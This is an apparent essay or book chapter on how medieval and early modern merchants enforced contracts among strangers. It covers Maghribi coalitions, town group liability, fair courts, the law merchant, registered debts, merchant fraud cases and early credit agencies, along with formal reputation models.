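Now divide the circle into M local markets of length L, each with a monitor in the middle. Checking the trades in one market costs φDL²/4. Each monitor also exchanges news about cheats with the upper body, which costs ψC because messages have farther to travel in a larger world. The total is M(φDL²/4 + ψC). More markets mean less distance to monitor but more messages to send. The best number of markets is ½√(φDC/ψ), which gives a total cost of

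√(φψDC³).

Suppose φ, ψ and D all equal 1. When C is 16, both systems cost 64. When C is 100, a single monitor costs 2,500, while five local markets and an upper body cost 1,000. With local markets and an upper body, the cost per trade still rises as the market grows, but doubling C raises it by about 41 percent, compared with 100 percent under a single monitor.

These savings depend on short messages. Dixit assumes that a local monitor usually reports only that all is well, and sends a name and photograph on the rare occasions when someone cheats. If the upper body had to reinvestigate every case, much of the advantage would disappear. Dixit also assumes that local monitors are always accurate, but recognises that they might favour a local trader over a foreigner and suggests having a foreign observer at the hearings.

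The diamond dealers' system has since weakened. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among the merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. In *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, he describes several pressures on them, including competition from lower-paid workers in India and the diamond company De Beers's strategy of selling directly to consumers. A dealer who expects less future business has less to lose by ignoring a judgment, so on Greif's logic these pressures would make the threat of exclusion less effective.

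### Why coalitions grow slowly

Members of a coalition can punish only people they recognise, and the punishment works only on those who want to keep dealing with the coalition. Maghribis could recognise each other by names, birthplaces and relatives. When Abūn's standing was in doubt, he signed his letter "al-Qabisi", after the North African city where he was born.

Outsiders were riskier to employ because an agent who did not expect work from other Maghribis had less reason to protect a reputation among them. A merchant would have to pay such an agent more to keep him honest. Greif finds between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents, or less than 2 percent. A shared religion and language might explain some of this, although he notes that Jews and Muslims often cooperated in other kinds of business.

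This limited how far the Maghribis could expand. When political and military changes opened new areas to trade, they looked for other Maghribis to act as agents there, but Dixit explains that such agents became harder to find. One solution was to marry into local Jewish trading families, as Maghribis in Egypt did before shifting more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families already worked.

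Merchants also had to begin each formal friendship face to face. A typical merchant dealt with about fifty others at a time and made many of the first contacts while travelling as an apprentice. Bernstein argues that a merchant who lost this network in middle age would need years of travel to replace it. The difficulty of building a network made established traders careful, but it also slowed the entry of new ones.

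The threat of losing future work was a much weaker deterrent for an agent who planned to leave trade. Abraham ben Saadya, a Maghribi merchant, sent his brother to Fustat with valuable goods to trade. The brother became a student of alchemy instead, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court to help him regain control of the goods. As Greif points out, the brother saw his future in alchemy, so it would hardly have mattered to him if no merchant ever hired him again.

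## Whole towns held liable for one merchant's debt, 1100s to 1300s

The Maghribis could discipline only people they recognised. From the 1100s to the 1300s, many European towns dealt with strangers through group liability, holding every member of a group answerable for what one member did. In a charter from the early 1130s, Henry I of England told everyone who owed money to Londoners to pay, or to come to London and prove that they owed nothing. If a debtor did neither, Londoners could seize goods in the city belonging to other people from the debtor's borough, village or county.

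Greif calls this practice the "community responsibility system" in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. A creditor complained to their own town's court, which checked the claim and asked the debtor's town for compensation. The court could also seize the goods of any merchant from the debtor's town who was within reach. This gave those merchants a strong reason to press their town to make the debtor pay.

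Town courts usually favoured their own people, but Greif argues that under this system their bias helped the foreign creditor. A court that cared about all the townspeople with goods abroad had to punish the merchant whose unpaid debt had put those goods at risk.

The creditor therefore needed to know only the debtor's name and town, not his past behaviour, because people in that town knew him and could find him. Merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, which made it easier to check where someone came from.

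### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a merchant from Ashby buys wool on credit in Boxford for £10, goes home and never pays. The seller spends £1 to complain to the Boxford court, which spends £1 checking the complaint. The court seizes £300 worth of goods from other Ashby merchants and asks Ashby for £12 to cover the debt and both costs. Ashby's court spends £1 on an enquiry, sends the £12 and fines the debtor £13. The debtor is £3 worse off than if he had paid for the wool.

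Ashby could refuse, but it would lose £300 in goods and all its future trade with Boxford, while complying costs the town £13 in total. If that trade earns Ashby's merchants £100 a year and δ is 0.9 from one year to the next, the future trade is worth £900 today. Boxford could keep the £300 in goods, but if its own merchants earn £80 a year from the trade, that would cost them £720 in future profits, so the court does better to return the goods.

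The threat is weak if the towns trade little. If Ashby had only £5 worth of goods in Boxford and earned 50p a year there, refusing would cost it £9.50, so it would rather protect the debtor.

Group liability also works on a merchant who is about to retire. He has no future deals to lose, but younger merchants from his town do, so the town's court punishes him if he defaults. *Communal responsibility and the coexistence of money and credit under anonymous matching* (Boerner and Ritschl, 2010) also models traders who are anonymous except for their citizenship, and finds that liability for one another helps make credit possible.

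Two courts could honestly disagree about a debt. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of a Pisan, Ubaldo Viscount, owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence authorised reprisals against it. Greif argues that the system needed some disputes like this, because Florentines could have invented debts if Pisa had always paid, and Pisans could have ignored real debts if Florence had never retaliated. Reprisals lasted for a limited time, and trade then resumed even if the creditor had not received full compensation.

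### How widespread it was

By 1256, about 65 percent of the people in England's larger towns lived in towns whose charters provided for such seizures. The practice appears in 33 of Florence's 44 surviving commercial treaties from before 1300. There is also evidence that people used these rules. Greif counts 36 disputes, seizures or interruptions of trade involving Florence between 1280 and 1298.

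It is less clear how much ordinary lending depended on group liability. The mayor of London referred to it in 59 of 139 surviving letters on economic matters from 1324 to 1333, but only about a quarter of these letters concerned commercial transactions. The others were about stolen goods or disputed tolls.

### Legal limits and decline

Group liability could hurt people who had nothing to do with a debt. Students in Bologna were already asking for protection from seizure in 1155. In England, the town charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272) required a defaulter to compensate any neighbour who lost goods because of him. If he did not, the town could take his property and expel him.

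Other rules gave merchants time to escape. A German law of 1231 required a grace period before any seizure, and by the early 1300s Florence normally allowed a month. Greif points out that the threat could still work once two towns traded enough, because the debtor's town would not want to lose that trade. In the example, Ashby would still pay £13 to protect future trade worth £900, even if all its merchants had already left Boxford with their goods.

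In England, the Statute of Westminster of 1275 banned seizing a person's goods for a debt unless that person owed the debt or had guaranteed it. The ban protected only people "of this realm", so foreign merchants could still lose goods over other people's debts. It also took effect slowly, as royal charters of 1284 and 1286 still allowed towns to use group liability. Group liability appears in 55 of the London mayor's 159 economic letters from 1360 to 1370, though by then these cases more often involved foreign towns than English ones.

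Greif believes the system declined because of the growth it had encouraged. In bigger towns, people were less likely to know all their fellow merchants. Someone from the nearby countryside could pose as a townsman, borrow money and go home, where the town's court had no authority. More trade also led to more disputes, and each reprisal interrupted more business.

Rich merchants had a further reason to object to group liability, because they had the most goods abroad for other towns to seize. They also gained little from it, since they could borrow on their own reputation and property. After such merchants took control of Florence in the later 1200s, the city made a series of treaties to move away from the practice. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish it, although reprisals over robbery and abusive taxes continued for centuries.

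The timing of exemptions is weaker evidence for this explanation. Greif notes that London, England's largest city, won an exemption for its merchants as early as the 1130s, as his theory predicts for a big and varied town. But London kept the right to seize other people's goods, so it may simply have been powerful enough to demand a one-sided deal.

Something better did not always replace group liability. English kings gradually built a system of individual liability, with registered debts and royal enforcement. Germany had no central ruler strong enough to do this, and merchants there sometimes hired a lord with a private army to make a town pay. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

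### The dispute over the Champagne fairs

Greif presents the Champagne fairs as a major example of group liability. He says the authorities there gave up legal power over visiting merchants, who remained subject to the laws of their own communities. Edwards and Ogilvie show that this is wrong for most merchants. Only Italian and Provençal merchants appointed consuls with jurisdiction over their own people, and they began only in the 1240s, some sixty years after they started coming to the fairs. Even then, the consuls could settle disputes only within their own group.

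The Champagne fairs used collective reprisals as a last resort. If a debtor left without paying, the fair-wardens, who were officials of the count of Champagne, wrote to the authorities where he was staying. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. The authorities could explain themselves or appeal to a higher court. Some stalled, and London delayed for seven years.

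The wardens also chose a different target than Greif's theory would suggest. In a case from 1299–1300, a Florentine in London owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. When London's mayor decided that the Florentine owed nothing, the wardens threatened to ban London merchants rather than Florentine ones, to punish the court system that had refused to enforce the debt.

Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that anyone used these bans to enforce merchants' contracts between 1180 and 1260, when the fairs already dominated European trade. They suggest that merchants usually paid because defaulters could avoid the fairs' courts only by giving up trade there. This is plausible for most merchants, but it does not explain why a merchant on a last visit would pay.

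Greif's account, published before their criticism, already accepts that legal proceedings usually came before a seizure, so the formality of the bans is not a serious problem for his theory. The lack of bans before 1260 is a serious problem, because it means that group liability cannot explain the rise of the theory's most famous example. The criticism does not affect the evidence from English towns and Florence.

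### Guild embargoes against rulers

A ruler strong enough to protect foreign merchants could also rob them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds, or associations of traders, solved this problem by threatening embargoes.

A single merchant's boycott would not work in their model. As trade grows, each additional merchant brings the ruler less revenue, until the ruler can rob one and lose almost nothing, so the others must also be willing to leave. But during an embargo, each merchant's business becomes much more valuable to the ruler, who can offer excellent terms to anyone who breaks the embargo and has good reason to honour them. The guild therefore needs a way to punish members who accept. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who defied an embargo could lose those rights.

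*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's later version of the argument, describes how German merchants learned to do this. In 1280 they joined most other foreign traders in leaving Bruges, in Flanders, because they were mistreated. After they returned, the city respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but broke its promises to the Germans, whose local association could not punish merchants in their home towns. In 1284 a group of German towns embargoed Norway. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. Another embargo of Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, succeeded even though only Germans took part.

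This sequence fits the model well, although the Germans may also have become more important customers over those years.

Greif and his colleagues also ask why rulers would have helped foreign merchants set up guilds if guilds were only cartels. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, answers that guilds shared their monopoly profits with the rulers who enforced their privileges. In 1711, for example, the state of Württemberg closed a widow's village shop after the retailers' guild complained. Ogilvie also notes that Amsterdam, which later became Europe's greatest trading city, barred merchant guilds.

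Much of Ogilvie's evidence concerns guilds in their home markets, while the embargo model is about merchants abroad. The same guild could have excluded competitors at home and enforced embargoes abroad, since the profits from exclusion made expulsion a strong threat. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) presents a revised model that needs no internal punishment but still requires guilds to restrict their membership. Guilds therefore have a reason to keep people out even in models where they promote trade.

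The Champagne fairs provide better evidence against the idea that merchants needed guilds for protection. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, the counts protected all visiting merchants because the fairs brought in so much money. After France took over Champagne in 1285, being organised did not protect merchants from the French king. Italian merchants had a joint association at the fairs by 1278, but he arrested them in 1291 and made them pay to keep trading. In January 1297 he also seized the goods of Flemish merchants. The prospect of losing the merchants' business did not stop him, and tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell by 60 percent between 1296 and 1298–99.

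### Discipline and membership

Group liability works only if the group can discipline its members and membership is hard to fake. The same conditions apply to any rule that makes an AI developer liable for every copy of its model.

Florence could sell a defaulter's property and banish him, but these penalties were less useful if he had already fled. Between 1254 and 1298 the city signed at least twelve treaties with other Italian cities that allowed each to detain the other's fugitive merchants. Discipline was harder still when the debtor was more powerful than the group, since townspeople could hardly fine their own ruler for failing to pay. *Prison bound?*, a study of the Dutch town of Dordrecht around 1300, finds that the town's travelling citizens served as security for their ruler's loans and suffered reprisals as a result.

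A case at the fair of St Ives in 1275 shows how people could exploit doubts about membership. The court summoned merchants from Leicester over a debt that Thomas of Coventry owed. They insisted he had never belonged to their town. Soon afterwards Thomas came to the fair, said he was from Leicester after all, and sued his accusers for the damage they had done him. They had no defence, so they replied that they were Londoners and the court had no authority over them.

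## Fair courts and the law merchant, 1100s to 1400s

The Leicester merchants at St Ives got into trouble because the court could not establish which town Thomas of Coventry belonged to. A court that keeps a record of each merchant by name does not need to know which town he belongs to. Milgrom and colleagues modeled such a court, in which the judge keeps records but cannot make anyone pay. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that legal work seldom starts from a situation without effective enforcement.

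### A judge who answers one question

Traders in the model never meet the same partner twice, and they know nothing about a partner's past unless they ask the judge. The payoffs are the same as before: 1 for an honest deal, α for cheating an honest partner and −β for the victim. Each deal has six steps.

1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
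2. They trade, and each of them either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if they asked in step 1.
4. If the victim dealt honestly and the partner cheated, the judge orders the partner to pay the victim J.
5. The loser pays or refuses. Paying costs the loser f(J), which can be much more than J if they live far away or have to sell land to raise the money.
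6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any judgment that the loser has not paid.

Traders deal honestly if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they don't trade, and both earn 0. Someone who refuses to pay a judgment therefore never finds a willing partner again.

Traders have a selfish reason to check a partner's past, because those who don't check can't appeal, and their partners can cheat them without consequences. The fees for checking also pay the judge even when there are no disputes.

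The central idea is that one fact, whether a trader has unpaid judgments, can replace the trader's whole history. In the village model, where traders punished a cheat by cheating back, people needed at least two rounds of history to tell a cheat from someone punishing one. In this model the judge works that out once, and only unjustified cheating leads to a judgment. A buyer who checks for unpaid judgments doesn't need to know whom the seller dealt with last year, what they quarrelled about or who was right. A seller who cheated and then paid the judgment has the same standing as one who never cheated.

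### When the loser will pay

Milgrom and colleagues prove that the system keeps everyone honest if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left-hand side is the value of a trader's good standing. Each future deal earns 1 minus the fee, and a trader with an unpaid judgment loses all of those deals. A trader who loses a case will pay the judgment only if paying costs no more than those deals are worth.

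The right-hand side sets two minimums. Paying must cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. The award must also be at least C, or victims would not appeal and the judge would never hear about the fraud. The judge therefore has to choose an award large enough to deter cheating and encourage complaints, but small enough that the loser would rather pay than leave.

In the paper's last example, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, so α is 7. Asking costs 0.33, appealing costs 3, and half of anything the loser hands over is lost on the way. The victim needs an award of at least 3 to make an appeal worthwhile, so the loser has to give up 6, which also cancels the extra profit from cheating. With δ at 0.9, good standing is worth 0.67 × 9, or 6.03, which is just enough to make the loser pay.

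The "judgment" of 6 for this case in the paper's table of examples is the cost to the loser. The victim receives only 3, which covers the appeal but none of the loss from the fraud. In this model, the award only has to be large enough to give victims a reason to complain.

If δ is 0.85, good standing is worth only about 3.8, and a cheat who loses the case will refuse to pay 6. Lowering the award does not help, because if paying cost the cheat 3.8, he would still come out 2.2 ahead, and the victim would have to spend 3 on an appeal to receive 1.9.

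Two lifelong partners need a δ of about 0.86 when α is 7. Strangers who share a judge need 0.9, mainly because the fee takes a third of their profit from each deal. The difference is small, given that the strangers would all cheat without the judge. The costs of appeals and payments don't reduce anyone's earnings as long as the system works, because nobody cheats and so nobody appeals.

### Mistaken and dishonest judges

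In the model, the judge always discovers who cheated, but real courts sometimes did not. In 1293, William Martin was sued at the St Ives fair for £11 that he owed to John of Abingdon, a London cloth merchant. Two days later Martin produced a receipt, supposedly from John, who lived sixty miles away and was not at the fair. John's representative called it a forgery and asked for a jury. The court ruled that the representative could not challenge another man's document, and fined him for making a false claim. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, concludes that the receipt was almost certainly false and that Martin knew the rule would protect it.

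Such mistakes change the numbers a lot. If victims in the last example can prove only half of the frauds, paying a judgment has to cost the loser 12 to make up for the half that go unpunished, and δ has to be about 0.95 before anyone will pay that much.

A judge might also threaten to falsely report that an honest trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can defeat this threat if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later deal. A trader who gives in has no profitable future left, so the best they can do is cheat today's partner and quit. A trader who refuses misses today's deal but keeps the later ones. The judge then gets no bribe and loses the fee, so the threat isn't worth making.

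This works if α − Q is at most (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), a stricter condition than the one for honest trade. In the last example, α − Q is 6.67 but good standing is worth only 6.03, so a trader would rather pay a small bribe, cheat and leave. Raising δ to 0.91 would prevent this. All three of the paper's numerical examples fail this stricter condition.

A cheat who bribes the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment is harder to stop, because both of them gain. Milgrom and colleagues say this is probably the most difficult case, and they do not solve it. A public notice, like the ones the diamond exchanges put up in their clubrooms, makes it harder for one corrupt official to hide a judgment.

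### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues believe that the Champagne fairs had many features of their model, but merchants there didn't have to ask about a partner before each deal. Officials controlled who could enter, so a merchant could presume that anyone at the fair had paid any judgments against them.

Edwards and Ogilvie found no private judges at the Champagne fairs. The counts of Champagne were appointing the fair-wardens by the 1170s. By the 1220s the wardens held a court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people.

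Merchants could also choose among several other courts. The count had his own, from village courts up to a high court at Troyes. Town courts sat as often as 46 times a year and had good reason to treat foreigners well, since court fees were the towns' only regular income. In Provins, the priory of St Ayoul took over all justice for the first seven days of the autumn fair. It charged low fees and judged quickly, and it drew so many merchants that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. After France annexed Champagne in 1285, merchants could appeal to the royal court in Paris, as a Genoese did in 1306 when the wardens rejected his claim against another Italian.

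Milgrom and colleagues allow for a judge who is a local official, so the wardens' official status is not a serious problem for their model. They suggest that a lord could appoint honest judges and tax the transactions those judges registered. The officials' power to punish is a bigger problem, because a court that can seize a debtor's cloth does not need other merchants to boycott the debtor. Milgrom and colleagues' own description of the fairs includes officials jailing cheats. They also give no example of a merchant asking a judge about a partner's record.

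Force was less useful once a debtor had left Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that such debtors usually paid because they did not want to give up the fairs. The model's condition makes the same comparison between the cost of paying and the value of future trade. In Edwards and Ogilvie's account, though, a debtor who had not paid stayed away for fear of the courts, while in the model the debtor stays away because nobody will trade with him.

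Edwards and Ogilvie also use the decline of the fairs to show how much the fairs depended on rulers. Tax revenue kept falling after the French king seized Flemish merchants' goods in 1297, and by about 1310 five of the six fairs brought in only about a fifth of what they had in 1296. They reject the usual explanations, sea transport and changes in Italian cloth-making, because the sea route from Italy cost more than the land route and the main changes in cloth-making came only in the 1320s. They blame the king for driving away the fairs' main customers and suppliers. Flemish cloth made up 40 percent by value of what one Sienese company bought at the fairs in 1294. In 1303 the king also banned exports of wool and unfinished cloth.

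This is good evidence that trade needed protection from the ruler, but weaker evidence of how merchants enforced contracts with one another, since no system of private judges could have stopped a king from seizing their goods. The confiscations also damaged debt enforcement. Some Flemish merchants could not pay their debts because the king had taken their property, and the fair authorities then banned them for not paying.

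### Was there a law merchant?

Milgrom and colleagues took their example from a broader account of medieval trade. Benson (2010) describes the law merchant as customary law that merchants made, judged and enforced themselves. He says that by about 1100 it governed nearly all trade in Europe and the Middle East.

The legal historian Emily Kadens rejects the idea that medieval merchants shared a universal law of their own. She points out that before about 1150 most European traders were farmers, craftsmen or fishermen who sold their surplus directly to consumers, often for immediate payment, so they had little use for a special law about deals between merchants. The phrase "law merchant" appeared only in the late thirteenth century, and only in England, where it meant certain procedures in courts that heard commercial cases. Merchants elsewhere had similar privileges, such as faster hearings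 and the right to use their account books as proof. In 1473 an English chancellor called the law merchant "law universal throughout the world", and seventeenth-century lawyers and writers took up the idea in a struggle over which courts should hear commercial cases.

Court records support her. Sachs studied the rolls of the St Ives fair, which survive from fourteen of the years between 1270 and 1324 and are the fullest from any English fair of the period. The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, whose men seized the goods of defendants who did not turn up, took people to jail and collected fines for his treasury. Merchants helped to decide cases, but unfree peasants did the same in manor courts. Customs also varied between English fairs and towns. The introduction to London's plea rolls on British History Online compares suits "according to the law merchant" with other commercial suits,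 and finds the same kinds of claim, proof and remedy in both.

Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, finds that merchants often sued in local courts that kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), Kadens accepts that merchants had their own customs, but argues that these might not have worked without public officials who could use force.

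The argument continues partly because people want to use the law merchant as a precedent. Sachs first came across it in 2000, when commentators were proposing a similar law for the internet. He traces the modern idea of the law merchant to the nineteenth-century German scholar Levin Goldschmidt. But Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, shows that Goldschmidt never claimed that medieval merchants had one uniform law, and that later writers, especially William Mitchell and Clive Schmitthoff, gave the idea its modern form. Dyble agrees with the critics about the Middle Ages, and reports that archival research has found almost no evidence of a universal customary law.

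### The model without the history

The model does not require a uniform law, because its judge only has to recognise cheating and could do so under the local rules of a single fair. Kadens's evidence on uniformity therefore does not count against it. The abbot's jail at St Ives and the wardens' powers in Champagne are a bigger problem for the model, because it is meant to explain how courts managed without force.

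The model is wrong, then, about how these fairs enforced contracts, but its proof still holds because it does not depend on what happened in Provins. It shows that strangers can have good reason to be honest even when nobody can make them pay, if they know one fact about each other. The New York diamond dealers fit the model better than the Champagne merchants did, because their exchanges publicise a trader's name only if the trader refuses to pay a judgment.

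By the same logic, such a system would fail if a cheat could come back under a new name with no unpaid judgments. Refusing to pay would then carry no penalty, so no award would be both small enough for the loser to pay and large enough to deter fraud. The system would also fail if the cheat could move to another fair where nobody had heard of the judgment. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness, since their model has only one trading centre.

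### When courts work better than communities

*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) examines which deals a community can protect and which need a court with coercive power. Its model builds on Dixit's circle of traders, in which people are more likely to meet and hear about those close to them. Anyone who learns that a trader cheated in the last round can refuse to deal with that trader. A court can order the cheat to pay damages, but it knows less about the trade than other merchants do and sometimes fails to recognise a valid claim.

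Small deals are often not worth taking to court. In Masten and Prüfer's numerical example, the victim of a fraud can claim damages of 1.5 times the profit from an honest deal, has a 45 percent chance of winning, and pays 1 unit to sue. A lawsuit brings in 0.675 times the honest profit on average, so suing is worthwhile only if that profit is at least about 1.5 units, and the court does not deter cheating on smaller deals.

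Large deals are harder for a community to protect because the temptation to cheat grows with the size of the deal, while the business a cheat stands to lose through gossip does not. If the most valuable deals are with distant partners, news of cheating is also less likely to reach the people the cheat will meet next. Communities therefore tend to protect smaller deals nearby, while courts protect larger ones far away. Deals in between may have no protection, because they are large enough that gossip doesn't deter fraud but too small to be worth a lawsuit.

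Community punishment can help a weak court, because a cheat then risks losing business as well as paying damages. But a court makes community punishment less effective. Suppose a wool dealer cheats a neighbour on a small sale. Without a court, a distant buyer who heard about it would refuse to deal with him. If the buyer can sue, he may still place a large order, because the threat of damages will keep the dealer honest. Cheating the neighbour then loses the dealer less business, so he has less reason to be honest in small deals that will never reach a court.

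Masten and Prüfer use this to explain why state courts took over from merchant courts. They suggest that better ships caused the change. The largest early medieval cargo ships carried less than 75 tons. Capacity roughly doubled at the end of the twelfth century, and by 1600 the largest ships carried at least 500 tons in the north and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean. As transport became cheaper and safer, distant trade became more valuable, and courts are better at protecting valuable distant deals. The usual explanation is that states grew stronger, but Masten and Prüfer point out that English royal courts already handled property and criminal cases in the twelfth century and chose not to enforce private agreements.

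Better ships could have had this effect, but that argument depends on merchant courts having relied on reputation. Masten and Prüfer found surprisingly little documentary evidence that the threat of ostracism made merchants obey these courts. They suggest the threat may have worked so well that merchants rarely had to carry it out. That is possible, but the jail at St Ives is a simpler explanation for why people obeyed that court.

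### Notaries and registered debts

A written record of a deal makes a later dispute easier to judge. In much of southern Europe, merchants went to notaries to record partnerships, apprenticeships and sales of land. Notaries had no power to enforce these agreements, but they were popular. Milgrom and colleagues infer that word of mouth was not enough to keep people honest, and that record-keepers were useful even without the power to enforce. In the terms of their model, a good record lowers C, because the victim has less to prove.

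Merchants at the Champagne fairs could also have the wardens witness a contract, and by 1247 the wardens used an official seal for this. But good records were not enough to keep merchants coming. At the Bar-sur-Aube fair, fees from sealing contracts rose from 67 livres in 1285 to 426 in 1319–20, while the total tax from that fair fell by more than half over roughly the same period.

England used state power to enforce recorded debts. Under the Statute of Acton Burnell of 1283, which Medieval Sourcebook's *Statuta de Mercatoribus* reproduces, a merchant selling on credit could take the buyer before the mayor of London, York or Bristol. The buyer acknowledged the debt and the date it was due. A royal clerk entered both on a roll and wrote out a bond, which carried the buyer's seal and the king's. If the buyer did not pay on time, the mayor could sell the buyer's goods immediately, without a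 trial about whether the debt existed. A debtor with no goods went to prison until he or his friends settled with the creditor.

The king charged a penny in the pound for this, or about 0.4 percent of the debt. If a merchant made a 10 percent profit on the sale, the fee was about 4 percent of that profit, compared with a third in the model's last example. The creditor also no longer needed other merchants to refuse to trade with the debtor.

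But the creditor depended on officials, who also needed reasons to do their jobs. Local valuers could help a debtor by overpricing his goods, so that the creditor got too few of them. Under the 1283 statute, valuers who did this had to buy the goods at their own price and pay the creditor. Sheriffs had no such incentive, and merchants soon complained that some sheriffs were deliberately delaying payment.

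The Statute of Merchants of 1285 let creditors have a debtor jailed straight away. The debtor then had three months to sell property and pay. If he did not, the creditor could take over all his goods and lands until they had covered the debt. A jailer who refused to take the debtor in became liable for the debt. To make tampering harder, the mayor and the clerk each kept a copy of the roll and one piece of the king's seal.

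People who were not merchants also began using the system, sometimes for debts of a halfpenny or a farthing. Because so many debtors complained, ordinances of 1311 limited the system to debts between merchants for merchandise, required four witnesses and named twelve towns where people could register debts. A statute in 1353 set up a faster procedure in certain trading towns, without the three months to sell property. The National Archives' *Chancery* catalogue lists 416 bundles of certificates from these registries, dating from 1284 to 1639. Creditors used the certificates to pursue debtors outside the town where the debt was registered. The certificates usually give each party's name, home and occupation, which would have helped a sheriff in another county find the right person.

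The many surviving certificates show that creditors thought the system worth using, but each one also records a debt that was overdue. Debtors who paid left only a cancelled entry in the local register. In one London entry from August 1285, on British History Online, Henry de Evere owed Bartholomew de Rivers for wine. Bartholomew's servant collected the money ten days late and had the entry cancelled. Another wine seller might have wanted to know that Henry paid late, but the clerk had made the entry only to help Bartholomew collect his money.

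## From merchants' gossip to credit bureaus, 1600s to today

In May 1622 the Star Chamber, a royal court in London, found the grocer Francis Newton guilty of cheating his trading partners on weight for nearly a decade. It fined him £1,000, an enormous sum, and made him apologise in front of his guild, the Grocers' Company. More than 100 people had given evidence in three lawsuits, and gossip about him had spread well into the countryside. Kadens's *Cheating Pays* shows that he stayed in business anyway. He was buying sugar again within weeks, took on three more apprentices, and died in 1630 owning land in the country and a shop in central London.

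The theories in earlier sections predict that Newton would be honest, because he traded with the same people for years, they all gossiped with one another, and he could not have traded in London if his guild had expelled him.

### How small cheats escape gossip

Newton bought currants, sugar and starch in bulk and sold mainly to provincial shopkeepers. He attracted them with low prices and made up his profit by cheating on the weights. His former apprentices described how he changed the chalked weight on a cask of currants from 2200 to 2300 and sold it at once to a close friend. When he bought starch, he slipped a twelve-pound weight into a bag nailed under the scale while someone distracted the seller. Some of his other cheats came to only a pound or two per container.

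Many shopkeepers had no scale large enough to check a full barrel. Those who found a shortage usually assumed it was a mistake, since scales were imperfect and apprentices did most of the weighing. Newton paid them the difference, and Kadens thinks he dealt honestly with customers he knew would check. Some of them later testified that he was an honest man.

A grocer who cheats twenty customers of ten shillings each, then refunds the two who notice, keeps £9 of the £10. If a refund is the only penalty, cheating pays unless every customer notices.

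Small cheats should be the easiest to deter, because they bring in so little. In the two-partner model, where an honest deal earns a profit of 1, a cheat that adds 5 percent to the profit on one deal gains the grocer 0.05. With δ at 0.9, the future deals with that customer are worth 9, so a chance of just over half a percent of losing the customer would be enough to keep the grocer honest.

But people who caught Newton cheating did not always stop dealing with him for good. Joyce Dancy, who made starch, heard that he was cheating her and had her barrels weighed at another grocer's shop before delivering them. Newton's shop recorded a weight eight pounds lower. After two grocers confronted him, he paid her £8 in compensation. She later went back to selling to him because he still offered the best price.

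None of the people Newton was accused of cheating sued him or complained to the guild. The cases came from personal quarrels. John Wall, another grocer, had fallen out with him over the lease of a shop, and Griffin Smith, a former apprentice, had expected to become Newton's partner. Many customers did not believe Wall and Smith, partly because Smith and his friends asked for their business straight after denouncing Newton. Witnesses also accused Wall and Smith of cheating on weight. Wall bankrupted himself pursuing the case.

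Newton's reputation had some effect. At least one customer left him, and another bought less from him while believing he had become honest. A single case can't show how common this was, and much of the evidence came from his enemies. But the case shows that gossip can reach almost everyone in a trade without driving out the person it is about.

### Manufactured reputations

Other merchants built false reputations from the start. Kadens (2019), in *The Dark Side of Reputation*, argues that trust was easy to manufacture because people often relied only on superficial signs. Her Oxford Law Blogs summary of the article describes two cases from early seventeenth-century London.

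Thomas Moxon, a young merchant, bought cloth on credit and secretly passed it to a partner to export. When the debts became too pressing, he fled overseas. The clothmakers had asked one London agent about him, but they had also relied on unchecked claims that he was a citizen of London, belonged to a privileged trading company, owned property in Yorkshire and might soon marry a woman with a large dowry. All of these claims were false, and none would have been hard to check.

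Paul Barrowe, a silk merchant, had a fashionable shop and paid sellers a third of the price in cash, so they took him for a rich man and gave him credit for the rest. An older merchant, Maurice Llewellyn, had arranged both the shop and the cash as a ruse. Both men stayed in business after a public lawsuit.

A membership list would have exposed one of Moxon's lies. Newton's shortages were small and each looked like an accident, so to catch him someone would have had to add up many of them from different customers' reports.

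### Tappan's Mercantile Agency

By the early 1800s, American wholesalers were selling on credit to shopkeepers they hardly knew. The shopkeepers came to New York and other eastern cities once or twice a year to buy goods, and paid months later. Weinberg (2018), in *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody*, cites an 1858 estimate that more than 150,000 country stores owed city wholesalers an average of $14,500 each. Together these debts came to more than half of the country's annual output.

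Shopkeepers could bring letters of recommendation, but these were unreliable. Large European firms such as Baring Brothers employed their own travelling investigators, which most American businesses could not afford. According to Financial History (2017), some New York wholesalers formed an association to share one investigator, but it did not last long.

Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant, disapproved of credit on religious grounds. He and his brother began to offer it only after they lost business to a boycott over their campaign against slavery. The financial panic of 1837 then ruined them. PBS's *Lewis Tappan* describes how he started keeping files on customers and used his contacts in the anti-slavery movement to find people who could report on others. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency, which sold reports on shopkeepers across the country.

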